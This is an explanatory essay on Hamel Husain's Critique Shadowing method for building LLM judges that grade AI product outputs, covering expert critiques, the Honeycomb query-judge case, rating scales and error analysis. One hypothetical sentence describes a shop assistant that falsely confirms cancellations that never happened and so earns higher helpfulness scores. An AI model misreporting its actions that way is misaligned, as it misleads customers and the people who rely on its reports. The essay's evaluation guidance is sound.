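# Hamel Husain's Critique Shadowing method for building an LLM judge

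## What the method is for and when a judge is worth building

Critique Shadowing is a method for building an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the output of an AI system. A team chooses one expert in the product's subject, who marks a set of outputs pass or fail and writes a short critique explaining each mark. The team then puts some of the critiques into the judge's prompt as examples and revises the prompt until the judge's marks agree closely with the expert's. The judge can then apply the same standard to far more outputs than the expert has time to read.

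Hamel Husain, who named the method, is a machine-learning engineer who consults for companies that build AI products. Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar also teach a paid course on testing such products, which more than 5,000 engineers and product managers have taken. Husain published the method on 29 October 2024 in an essay then titled "Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge That Drives Business Results", a sequel to "Your AI product needs evals" from earlier that year. The essay is now on Husain's site under the title *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (Husain, 2024). It draws on work with more than 30 companies but describes only one case in detail, a query-writing assistant at the software company Honeycomb, and offers no controlled comparison with other ways of building a judge.

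Husain and Shankar (2026), in *AI Evals*, distinguish two kinds of eval (short for "evaluation"), model benchmarks and product evals. A benchmark compares general-purpose models on shared tasks, such as graduate-level science questions. A product eval checks whether one product does what its makers want. It covers the whole product, including the model, the prompts, the data the system looks up and the ordinary code around it.

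In their example, a customer asks an online shop's assistant to cancel an order. The assistant looks up the account, picks an order, calls a cancellation tool and writes a reply. A trace is the full record of this, from the first message through the tool calls and retrieved data to the final answer. One eval might check from the trace that the assistant picked the right order. Another might check that it waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer the order was cancelled. A high score on a science benchmark gives the shop little information on either point, because the benchmark doesn't involve the shop's systems.

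### Four mistakes

In Husain's experience, teams that use language models to grade output tend to make the same four mistakes. They track more metrics than they can manage. They score on arbitrary scales, usually 1 to 5 on several dimensions, without defining the difference between a 3 and a 4. They leave out the people who understand the subject. And they never check whether their measurements reflect anything that matters to users or the business.

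These habits usually produce a dashboard of average scores. If the cancellation assistant's "helpfulness" score climbs from 3.2 to 3.7 in a week, the team still does not know whether fewer customers had the wrong order cancelled. An assistant that warmly confirms cancellations that never happened might well earn the higher score. Husain and Shankar therefore advise against measuring quality with the ready-made metrics, such as helpfulness and coherence, that come with evaluation software. They allow experienced teams to use these metrics only to pick out odd traces for a person to read.

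Husain also makes the stronger claim that the experts' verdicts Husain has analysed have tended not to correlate with scores of this kind. The essay gives no figures, so this is best read as a consultant's report of what clients' data looked like. The reasoning behind the complaint is easier to assess. A team without an expert has nothing to validate a metric against and no good grounds for dropping one, so metrics naturally pile up. When a client insists on measuring eight things from 1 to 5, Husain advises holding out for a single pass/fail judgment from the expert and using the critiques to find out which of the eight matter.

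### Why a model's standards need checking

All this would be unnecessary if a capable model already judged as an expert does. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues tested that assumption in dietetics and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, published in October 2024, the same month as Husain's essay. They wrote 25 questions for each field and collected two answers to each, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer in each pair and explained why. GPT-4, acting as the judge, did the same.

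The judge's overall preference matched the experts' 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health, where chance would give 50%. Experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist, agreement rose by four points in each field, to 68% and 64%. Each field had 25 comparisons, so four points is one comparison. The role also lowered agreement on some questions, such as which mental-health answer was clearer, where it fell from 70% to 40%.

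The written explanations are more instructive than the percentages. GPT-4 tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers a worried client could take in. It also missed content that the experts considered dangerous. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms, and GPT-4 did not flag cases like this. A team that relied on such a judge to build a health assistant would get good scores for outputs its expert would want to stop.

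These results are for a 2024 model working from a general prompt, with no examples of how these particular experts reason. They show where a team starts before fitting the judge to an expert, and they aren't evidence against fitting it. Disagreement between experts also complicates the idea of matching "an expert's standards". If two dietitians disagree on one comparison in four, no judge can agree with both every time, so the team has to decide whose verdict counts. Husain recommends naming one person, the principal domain expert.

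Models have improved enormously since then, but not evenly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark released in August 2026, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researcher was strongly confident and the two scores were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents at the time.

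With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so it is hard to rank the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, some evidence suggested that models focused too much on how well each one answered it.

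If not for one thing, I would argue from the evidence that someone building a judge for a shop assistant should worry less about this than the numbers suggest.

TASTE tests choices between pairs, whereas a product judge sees one output and gives it a pass or a fail. Predicting which research idea an expert will favour is also far harder than noticing that an assistant confirmed a cancellation that had failed. A commenter on the copy of *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong objected that both people and models had too little to work with, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 had few tokens and no web search. Still, a model's strength on general tests did not predict its agreement with the experts, so a team has to measure that agreement on its own outputs rather than infer it from the model's reputation.

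### The seven steps

Critique Shadowing builds that measurement into the making of the judge. In outline, the steps are:

1. Find the principal domain expert, the one person whose judgment defines acceptable output.
2. Create a dataset of real or synthetic user requests that covers the product's features, situations and kinds of user.
3. Have the expert mark each output pass or fail and write a critique.
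4. Fix the errors this turns up, and return to step 3 until the system is stable.
5. Build the judge from the expert's examples, and revise its prompt until its verdicts agree with the expert's.
6. Perform error analysis: find where failures concentrate, read them and count their causes.
7. Create specialised judges for particular failures, if any still need one.

The steps form a loop. When the team makes fixes after step 6, it returns to step 3. Husain also repeats the review at intervals and whenever something important changes, such as the underlying model.

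In three of the seven steps, the team finds or fixes faults in the product, and it could do most of that work without a judge. Near the end of the essay, Husain calls the judge a "hack" for getting people to look carefully at their data, which he says is where the business value lies. If he is right, a team should ask whether it needs a judge before building one.

### Code, reading or a judge

Husain and Shankar recommend that a team start by reading traces and fixing what it can. Many failures occur because nobody wrote a preference, such as a wish for short replies, into the prompt. Adding the missing instruction takes almost no work, so building a judge to detect long replies would be wasted effort.

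Code is the easiest way to check for the remaining failures that a rule can detect, and the team needs no expert labels to calibrate it. For the cancellation assistant, the trace records when the tool returned and when the assistant told the customer the order was cancelled, so a few lines of code can compare the two times. Husain and Shankar give the example of a contact-management assistant, which can be tested by telling it to add a person and then querying the database to confirm that there is exactly one matching record. A check with a single rule may need only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail.

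Reading outputs by hand is better when there are few of them or they are quick to assess. Husain gives the example of an independent developer who knows the subject, already has the test data and can look through enough of it in a few hours. This developer can skip the judge, at least at first, and apply what they learn directly to the product. For a minimal setup, Husain and Shankar suggest that one expert spend 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

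A judge is worth building when a failure persists after the prompt has the right instructions, no rule can detect it, and the team expects to work on it repeatedly. The cancellation assistant's failure to hand an upset customer to a human when it should might be one example. The shop's policy may be clear, but applying it requires reading the conversation, and each revision of the prompt can change what the assistant does.

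Husain and Shankar say a judge requires 100 or more labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and experts. Elsewhere in the same guide, they recommend 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure. At an assumed three minutes per output, an expert would need seven and a half hours to label 150 outputs. Judges for five separate failures would take most of a working week from the person whose time is hardest to get. The maintenance continues for as long as the judge runs. Husain and Shankar also advise retiring evals that everything passes, and retiring resource-intensive ones such as judges sooner than checks that need fewer resources.

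They set no threshold of frequency or harm above which a judge becomes worthwhile, and one seems hard to set. A rare failure that sends a customer's medicine to the wrong address may justify building a judge, while a common one that makes replies slightly stiff may not. Error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80% of development time on their own projects, and they tell teams to expect most of that effort to go into understanding failures rather than building automated checks.

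A judge in this sense normally grades traces after the system has produced them, so that the team can improve the product. A guardrail instead checks outputs as they are produced and blocks harmful or inappropriate ones before they reach the user. Because the user is waiting, a guardrail has to be fast, and its false alarms withhold good answers. A judge can take longer, and its false alarms mostly waste a reviewer's time. Husain prefers not to fine-tune judges (train a model further on examples of the task), but he considers fine-tuning useful for guardrails, especially small classifiers.

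## Collecting the expert's verdicts and critiques

In steps 1 to 4, the team chooses one expert, whose standard the judge will copy, and collects a set of outputs with that expert's verdict and critique on each. A poor choice of expert is hard to notice later, because the team always measures the judge against that expert's verdicts.

### Choosing the expert

Husain finds that most organisations have one person, or perhaps two, whose judgment is crucial to the product. For a mental health assistant this might be a psychologist, for a support chatbot the director of customer service, and in a small company the founder. He warns developers against taking the role themselves or giving it to someone convenient, such as their manager. Independent developers have to fill the role themselves, and he asks them to be honest about how much they know.

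Husain gives mostly practical reasons for relying on one expert. Colleagues disagree about what is acceptable, and a single decision-maker keeps the verdicts consistent. Experts also have expectations they can't state in advance, which become clear when they judge real outputs. Husain adds that experts who have helped to shape a product are more likely to approve of it. That may help the project survive inside a company, but it is also a reason to doubt the expert's verdicts.

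A single expert's taste may not match that of the users. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study disagreed on one comparison in four, and appointing one of them would have hidden this disagreement without resolving it. A judge that copies an unrepresentative expert repeats that expert's bias on thousands of outputs. Husain addresses a narrow version of this problem in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, where he says that a team that must rely on its leaders should regularly check their assumptions against feedback from real users.

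The same check seems sensible for any expert. If customers complain as often about the cancellations the expert passed as about the ones the expert failed, the expert is probably judging by something customers don't care about. Whether to trust users over the expert depends on the kind of failure. Clients know better than a dietitian whether an answer confused them, but few would notice that it recommended a dangerous dose.

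In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar call the expert a "benevolent dictator" but accept that large organisations, or companies serving several cultures, may need more than one annotator. The annotators first label the same outputs independently and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two people who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time, so if they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. The annotators then meet to find which part of the written standard caused each disagreement, revise it and relabel the affected outputs. A domain expert settles any remaining disagreements and records the reasons. If a team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad.

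### Assembling the cases

The expert needs a varied set of interactions to evaluate. Husain varies them along several dimensions, typically the product's features, the scenarios it has to handle and the personas of its users. For a shop, order tracking is a feature, a customer with three open orders asking "Where's my order?" is a scenario, and a new user or a busy professional is a persona. A product that people never talk to directly may not need personas.

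Real interactions are the best material for the expert to review, but when there are too few, a language model can write the user's side. In one of Husain's examples, the model writes a short, irritated message demanding the status of an order, and the team makes sure the order number doesn't exist in the database. The team then sends the message through the real system and records everything that happens. Because the model writes only the request, any failure in the reply comes from the product.

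Eugene Yan, who also builds and writes about LLM judges, gives a reason for keeping to this division in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (2025). He argues that defects a strong model writes on request tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle to resemble production failures. When he needs more failures, he runs smaller, less capable models on the task and collects the mistakes they make while trying to do it well. These mistakes are genuine, though a weak model may fail in ways that the product's own model no longer does.

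A model asked only for "test queries" produces generic, repetitive ones. Husain and Shankar recommend writing 20 combinations of the dimensions by hand, having a model extend the list, and then using a separate prompt to turn each combination into a query. They also warn that you can't tell from synthetic queries how common a failure is among real users. These queries are least reliable for specialised documents such as medical records, for languages with little training data, and for groups of users that models represent poorly.

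Husain recommends at least enough data to cover each combination of dimensions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. His example tables list six features, seven scenarios and six personas, which make 252 combinations, although many make little sense, such as a wrong order number in a translation request. The expert reviews fewer examples. Husain starts with about 30 and continues until no new kinds of failure appear and he has stopped learning anything.

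The 2026 guidance keeps the figure of 30 and adds a second stage. First, a person annotates at least 30 traces from a varied pool of roughly 100 without help. An AI agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar keep the agent out of the first stage because its early guesses can bias the reviewer. They recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing as long as new ones reveal a new type of failure or change an existing one.

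This stopping rule can miss uncommon failures. If traces are a random sample and a failure occurs in one of every 20, a reviewer has a 21% chance of seeing no example of it in 30 traces and less than a 1% chance in 100. If a failure occurs in one of every 100 traces, the chance of missing it is still 37% after 100. Reviewers therefore need to search deliberately for rare, serious failures, for instance among unusually long conversations or ones with repeated retries. Reading far more traces in one go can also lead to missed failures, since Yan reports that people can miss as many as half the defects once they tire after hundreds of samples.

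### One question and a written reason

For each interaction, the expert answers one question: "Did the AI achieve the desired outcome?" The expert does not have to work out the technical cause of a failure at this stage.

To judge a response well, the expert has to see what the system did. Husain recommends showing the conversation on one screen with anything else relevant, such as the customer's subscription, the stock level at the time or a way to search the database. When the system is supposed to book an appointment, Husain and Shankar suggest asking whether the appointment now exists, rather than whether the software call to create it succeeded. They also want reviewers to note problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, if the assistant says an order has shipped but has no way to fetch a tracking link, the reviewer still notes the missing link.

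Husain says a critique must be detailed enough for a new employee to understand and to serve later as an example in the judge's prompt. He finds that people often write too little.

In one interaction, a customer asks to cancel a flight booking for next week, and the assistant replies that it has cancelled the booking and sent a confirmation email. The expert passes it because the assistant did what the customer asked, but writes that not asking the customer to confirm first was a "critical oversight". In the other, a customer wants help with a billing statement, and the assistant asks for an account number and full name. The expert fails it because the assistant did not first verify the customer's identity securely, and also calls this a "critical oversight".

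Husain explains that outputs pass when they meet the user's primary need and fail when they miss the main objective or compromise something important, such as user experience or security. The first example could also fail under this rule, because cancelling the wrong flight is a bad user experience. Perhaps identity checks matter more than a confirmation step because they protect customers from strangers rather than from their own haste. That distinction is defensible, but neither critique states it. A new employee or an LLM judge could just as easily infer that finished tasks pass and unfinished ones fail.

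Husain simplified these examples for brevity, and an expert with the full trace might have had a good reason for both verdicts. A more usable critique of the flight example would state that reason, such as "Passes because the customer had only one booking next week. With two, the assistant would have had to ask which." The reader would then know which fact decided the verdict and what change would reverse it.

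Even with a better critique, a single overall verdict hides differences between passing responses. Husain passed both the flight cancelled without confirmation and a correct answer to "What's the capital of France?", so they count equally toward the pass rate. If developers later add a confirmation step, the product will be safer but the pass rate won't change. The critiques record which passes lacked a confirmation, so the team can count them separately later.

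### Pass/fail or a score from 1 to 5

Husain tells teams to stick to pass/fail when starting out. Together, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* and *AI Evals* give four main reasons not to use a rating scale: people don't know what to do with a 3 or a 4, they interpret the scale differently, they choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and scales need larger samples to show a difference.

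Yan's experience agrees with Husain's on the first point. Stakeholders sometimes ask Yan for finer scores so they can move the pass mark later, but none has ever moved it. They end up asking for a recommended threshold and reporting the pass rate. Still, a bare "fail" gives a developer no more to work with than a bare "2". Developers learn what to fix from the critique, which an expert could attach to either.

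The evidence that people apply pass/fail labels more consistently than labels with more levels is mixed. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled how a language model's answers had changed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.68 on a two-way distinction and lower on five levels, for which the paper gives both 0.45 and 0.54. The researchers got the two-way figure by merging the five labels, so the annotators never made a yes/no judgment directly.

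*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated scoring of students' answers, reports less favourable results. It measures agreement among human raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On economics tasks, agreement was 0.68 for one yes/no criterion but only 0.17 for another, which concerned argumentation. It was about 0.3 for two other criteria, one scored from 0 to 3 and the other from 0 to 4. What the raters were judging seems to have mattered at least as much as how many options they had. Differences between raters matter less in Critique Shadowing, where one expert gives all the verdicts, though that expert can still use a scale differently from one week to the next.

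#### When both answers are reasonable

Husain and Shankar think raters use the middle of a scale to hide uncertainty, but sometimes more than one answer is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases when the instructions allow only one answer. People and models may settle them differently, which distorts any comparison between the two.

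Suppose 20 of 100 outputs could reasonably pass or fail, and the expert passes them all. Judge A fails those 20 and marks the other 80 correctly, so it agrees with the expert 80% of the time. Judge B passes the 20 but gets ten of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. Based on agreement rates, the team would choose Judge B, although Judge A disagrees with the expert only on outputs the expert could also have failed.

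Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with the usual single-answer method performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with their own method, which lets raters choose every answer they find reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a simpler equivalent for yes/no questions, which is to add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

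Husain could reply that the principal domain expert's role is to settle such cases, and that a product team needs a decision. This is fair when the expert has a reason for the decision and writes it down, but an arbitrary verdict is no help in building the judge. The expert can still give these outputs a pass or fail and flag them as borderline, so that the team doesn't use them to choose between judges.

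*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents' tool use, also recommends keeping a middle option. In its test, converting verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 into two categories produced a ranking of judges almost unrelated to the original. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded judges that hedged. The result is a good reason not to merge categories carelessly afterwards, but it is little evidence about judges that give pass/fail verdicts from the start.

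#### Sample size

The claim that scales need larger samples is the easiest to check, and as a general rule it is wrong. Suppose the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution and a team wants to know whether a new prompt has raised the average slightly. It can average the expert's scores, or it can pass everything above a cut-off and watch the pass rate. The pass rate keeps this share of the information in the scores:

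φ(z)² / [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the pass rate, z is the distance of the cut-off from the average in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. With the cut-off at the median, the share is 2/π, or about 64%, so the team needs 157 verdicts to get as much information as 100 scores would provide. If 90% of outputs pass, the share falls to 34% and the team needs about 290 verdicts.

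Pass/fail verdicts need fewer cases than scores on a scale only if the scores are much noisier. Even if the verdicts contained no error and half the outputs passed, the random error in the scores would need a standard deviation about three-quarters as large as that of the real differences in quality. If the expert forms a rough score and then converts it to pass or fail, the verdict has the same error as the score, and the scale always needs fewer cases.

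The calculation makes the 1-to-5 scale look slightly better than it is, since real ratings are also rounded. It also assumes that the team cares about average quality. A team that wants to know how often the assistant cancels the wrong order needs a failure rate, which pass/fail labels measure directly. Pass/fail verdicts may also be quicker to give, as Husain and Shankar say, although the expert has to write a critique either way.

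#### Experiments with different scales

Two experiments from 2026 varied the scale, but neither compared pass/fail with a scale on the same outputs.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100, measured by an intraclass correlation where 1 means identical scores. The study had no pass/fail condition, and raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. The type of task mattered far more than the scale. On 0 to 5, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether sentences had similar meanings and 0.517 for open-ended answers. Li and colleagues also cite older studies in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales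 than on coarse or binary ones, which counts against Husain's preference for pass/fail verdicts.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer models on rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Finer scales did slightly better, with an average error of 0.44 points against 0.55 for coarser scales when converted to a 1-to-7 scale. The study used binary verdicts only for a different task, checking answers against a known solution.

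Husain and Shankar replace a rating scale with separate pass/fail checks. A reviewer records that an answer included four of five expected facts, for example, instead of rating its accuracy from 1 to 5. The count shows gradual progress, as a scale would, and gives each point a definite meaning, but it treats all facts equally, even if the missing one is the dose of a medicine. Yan makes an exception to pass/fail for subjective comparisons, such as which of two summaries is more concise. He allows a tie as well as a win or loss, because forcing a choice between near-identical outputs adds noise.

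### Criteria drift

The expert's standard is likely to change while they grade, whatever labels they use. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners spend up to 40 minutes with a tool for building automated checks. The supplied task was to extract well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants graded outputs thumbs up or down while thinking aloud.

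The researchers observed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading leads them to change the criteria. They call this criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but later passed outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

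The study was small, and its participants were developers working on an unfamiliar task. It also isn't independent support for Husain's method, because Shankar now teaches with him. Still, it shows why a team shouldn't settle on a detailed rubric before anyone has read outputs. An expert who moves from "all" to "most" may understand the task better, or may be getting used to what the system produces. A team can check by having the expert judge some early outputs again without seeing the old verdicts, then explain any verdicts that changed.

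### Fixing obvious errors first

The critiques will have revealed some faults that the team can fix without a judge, and it does this in step 4. For the flight assistant, developers could make the software block any cancellation the customer hasn't confirmed.

Fixing the faults the expert has already found before building the judge saves the team from building a judge for them. It also keeps the judge's examples current, because fixes change the outputs, and verdicts on replies the product no longer gives make poor examples. The expert therefore marks new outputs after each round of fixes, which also shows whether a fix has caused a new failure.

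## Writing the judge's prompt and revising it with the expert

Once the team has fixed the obvious faults and collected critiques of the new outputs, it can start building the judge. Husain's main example comes from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software. Customers search their data with structured queries that newcomers find hard to write, so Honeycomb built Query Assistant, which turns a request in plain English into a query.

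Code can test whether a query runs, but a query that runs may still be useless to the person who asked for it. Husain ran into this problem while working with Phillip Carter, a product manager at Honeycomb, on whether to fine-tune a model for Query Assistant. Carter became the domain expert, and on the o11ycast podcast (*Ep. #79, AI and Otel*), Husain recalls wanting to "scale" Carter's judgment with an LLM judge.

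### The Honeycomb prompt

The prompt in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* begins with the model's role as an evaluator who knows Honeycomb's query language and what is useful for analysis. It then provides a reference for the language, guidelines for evaluating queries, and three graded examples. Each example includes a request, the query Query Assistant generated, Carter's critique, and the outcome. The prompt ends with the new request and query, and an instruction to write a detailed critique and then give a pass or a fail.

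In one example, the user typed "show me slowest trace". A trace is the record of one request passing through a customer's software, made up of many timed steps that share a trace ID. Query Assistant's query took the largest value of `duration_ms`, sorted from largest to smallest and kept one result. The query doesn't group by trace, so Honeycomb calculates a single maximum across all traces and shows how it changes over time. The user might learn that something took nine seconds, but not which trace it was. Grouping by `trace.trace_id` would give each trace its own row, and the sort and limit would then leave only the slowest.

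In the critique, Carter accepts the maximum and the sort order, names the missing grouping, and explains what the user would see instead. Unlike the critiques of the flight and billing replies, this one makes clear what change would reverse the verdict. Another example in the prompt reinforces this point: a user asks for traces from a certain IP address, the query groups by trace ID, and Carter passes it.

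In the remaining example, a user wants a count "per hour", and the query covers exactly one hour. Carter marks the query as a fail because an hourly count is only useful over a longer period, which he puts at 36,000 seconds (ten hours) or more. Few people would think to write that down in advance, and a model that had only the language reference could reasonably have passed the query.

The order of critique and verdict matters because a language model writes its answer from start to finish. If it writes the critique first, it can use it to reach a verdict. Otherwise, it can only justify the verdict it has already given. The order probably matters less for newer models that reason before they answer, but the critique still helps whoever revises the prompt see where the judge went wrong.

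Every query gets the same three examples. Husain mentions a more advanced version in which software picks examples that suit the query being judged.

### Revising the prompt with a spreadsheet

The essay describes the revision process briefly, and Husain's earlier *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (2024) gives some further details. Every few days, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 queries with the judge's critique and verdict on each. Carter added his own critique and verdict, along with the query he would have wanted. Husain compared Carter's assessments with the judge's, rewrote the prompt by hand and recorded how often the two agreed.

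After three rounds they agreed on more than 90% of queries. Carter failed about half the queries, so a judge that passed everything would have scored only about 50%. (Raw agreement is much less informative when failures are rare.)

Husain doesn't state how many queries the 90% figure covers, or whether the judge did as well on queries that weren't used to revise the prompt. If the last batch contained 50 queries and the judge matched Carter on 46, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 81% to 97%. The case shows that a few low-effort rounds of revision can produce a judge that agrees with its expert most of the time, but the exact rate of agreement remains uncertain.

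#### Who moved toward whom

Carter told Husain that reading the judge's reasoning made him realise he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. Husain says he has seen this repeatedly and counts it as a benefit, which it may well be. An expert who has passed one ungrouped query and failed another needs to notice the inconsistency, and a critique that spells out the grouping rule makes it hard to miss.

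But Carter could also see the judge's verdict before he gave his own, so agreement can rise because he defers to the judge as well as because the prompt improves. Suppose Carter would have agreed with the judge on 40 of 50 queries without seeing its verdicts. If he is unsure about five of the other ten and goes along with the judge on those, agreement rises from 80% to 90% without any change to the prompt.

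Neither account shows whether this happened at Honeycomb. Husain and Shankar's later rule that a person annotates the first traces without an agent's help guards against the same bias. The spreadsheet could easily hide the judge's columns until Carter had entered a verdict, then reveal them and let him record any change of mind in a separate column. The team would calculate agreement from his first verdicts and use the changes to improve the written standard. Criteria drift is normal, so some changes are welcome, but the expert should be able to state the rule behind each one and apply it to earlier queries too.

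The choice of queries also affects the agreement figure. After the first two rounds of review, Husain tends to look for cases similar to known errors, while still including some random ones. This is a good way to find a judge's weak spots, but it makes agreement in later rounds hard to compare with the first.

### When the judge and the expert still disagree

Most of the faults Husain sees in judge prompts involve the examples. Some prompts have no critiques, or critiques too short for the model to learn from. Others have examples that are all alike, so the judge does poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Others leave out information the expert used, such as the customer's details or the state of the system.

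The Honeycomb prompt may have this last fault. Its examples show the request and the query but not the columns in the customer's data. Unless the reference material listed those columns, the judge could not check whether one such as `net.host.ip` existed.

Husain has seen the whole process fail when the product tries to do too much, such as a chatbot that promises to do anything a user wants. It has also failed when the team skipped part of the method, such as the principal expert or proper critiques, or expected more agreement than was feasible. In these cases he tries to fix the underlying cause, and if that doesn't work, he relies more on human review.

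These conditions are sensible to check, but they also make the method hard to prove wrong. A team that follows every step and gets 70% agreement can always conclude that its product was too broad or its hopes too high. It would be better to decide before starting what level of agreement would make the judge worth using, and how many rounds to try before giving up.

By 2026, Husain and Shankar had more specific advice for this situation in *AI Evals*. They recommend collecting at least 50 passing and 50 failing examples and reading the cases where the judge and the expert disagree. If the team has trouble deciding whether an example should pass, the team needs to refine its definition of success. They say the most common mistake is having one judge check for too many kinds of error.

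### From verdicts to causes

When the judge agrees with the expert often enough, the team runs it on more interactions and calculates how often the product fails in different situations. This is step 6 of the 2024 method. Husain tells teams to use only interactions they haven't already used to build the judge, because the others would bias the result. His table of failure rates is an illustration rather than client data, and two of its figures can't be exact: no whole number of failures gives 24.3% of 42 or 19.7% of 32. Rearranged by type of user, it looks like this:

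| Feature and scenario | New users | Expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Order tracking, several matches | 24.3% of 42 | 18.4% of 38 |
| Order tracking, no matches | 75.0% of 20 | 23.3% of 30 |
| Contact search, several matches | 22.9% of 35 | 19.7% of 32 |
| Contact search, no matches | 68.0% of 25 | 21.4% of 28 |

Failures are concentrated among new users whose search finds nothing. A team that looked only at the scenario would see that 44% of no-match requests fail and might rewrite the replies for everyone, even though expert users fail about as often there as in other scenarios. These figures come from the judge's verdicts, and the table would show the same pattern if the judge were unusually harsh on replies to beginners. The expert should therefore read some of the failures in the worst cells before anyone acts on them.

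The team also finds the causes of failures by reading them. In Husain's example, a new user asks about order #ABC123. The system finds no such order, but retrieves the correct format for order numbers and a note that new users should check their confirmation email. But it only tells the user to check the number and try again. Husain classifies this as "missing user education" and suggests improving the product's prompt, since the system had already found the information the user needed.

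He then counts the causes of 20 failures, again as an illustration. Missing user education accounts for eight, authentication or access problems for six, poor handling of context for four and inadequate error messages for two. He says a team can make good progress with this kind of count in 15 minutes.

A count like this can show a team where to begin, but reclassifying a few cases could change the order of the categories. The reply about order #ABC123 would fit just as well under poor handling of context, because the system left out information it had retrieved, or under inadequate error messages. Moving two such cases from the first category to the third would leave three categories tied at six. The count also doesn't measure severity, and a customer being locked out of an account may matter more than one getting an unhelpful hint.

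After fixing a fault, the team writes a test for it, in code where possible. In Step 7, the team may build specialised judges for faults that code can't detect. Husain's example is a product that has trouble citing sources correctly. He warns against starting with specialised judges, because a team can't know which failures deserve the effort until it has studied them.

### One judge for each failure

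By late 2026, Husain and Shankar had moved error analysis to the start of the method, so that a team builds a judge only for a failure the analysis has identified. Specialised judges, which were an optional last step in 2024, have become the normal kind.

*Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) turns this advice into instructions for AI coding agents. One set covers judge prompts, and Kortix's *write judge prompt* reproduces it. Before writing a prompt, the team needs an identified failure, at least 20 passing and 20 failing examples, and good reason to think code can't check for it. Code can sometimes handle a check that seems to need judgment. For instance, an AI interview coach should ask about specific past events rather than typical behaviour, and a search for words such as "usually" and "normally" might catch most questions that break this rule.

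The prompt is much like Honeycomb's and also puts the critique before the verdict. The main addition is an explicit definition of pass and fail for the one failure being judged. In the example, a judge checks whether an estate agent's email suits the type of client. For a luxury buyer, formal language passes and "check out this pad!" fails, while a first-time buyer should get a warm email without financial jargon. Two to four examples are usually enough, and Husain and Shankar consider borderline ones the most valuable.

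They also limit what each judge sees. The judge of tone gets the email and the type of client. A judge that checks whether an answer is faithful to its sources gets the answer and the retrieved text, and one that checks database queries gets the request, the query and a description of the database. *AI Evals* warns that extra context can make a judge worse, and suggests removing one piece at a time to see whether the judge agrees less often with the human labels. This is compatible with Husain's earlier complaint about missing context, since the judge should still get everything the expert needed for that decision.

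The Honeycomb judge gave a single verdict covering grouping, time ranges and anything else that made a query bad. Under these rules, it would probably be split into separate checks, so a team could see which fault had become more common. Some checks might not need a model. For example, code could flag any query with a range of less than ten hours when the user asks for results "per hour".

However, a narrow judge that looks only for missing groupings will pass a query that is bad in a way nobody has seen before, whereas an overall judge might catch the problem. Teams that follow the newer advice therefore depend more on people continuing to read new traces.

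### Automatic prompt tuning

In 2024, Husain revised judge prompts by hand and reported little luck with DSPy, a tool that optimises prompts automatically. Husain and Shankar now accept such tools for the later stages of the work. Their example is GEPA, an algorithm that tries changes to a judge's prompt and measures whether they improve agreement with human labels. In *Judge the Judge*, Mabrouk (2026) taught a workshop on using GEPA to build four targeted judges from 599 annotated conversations with an airline's support agent, many more examples than Carter labelled in any one batch.

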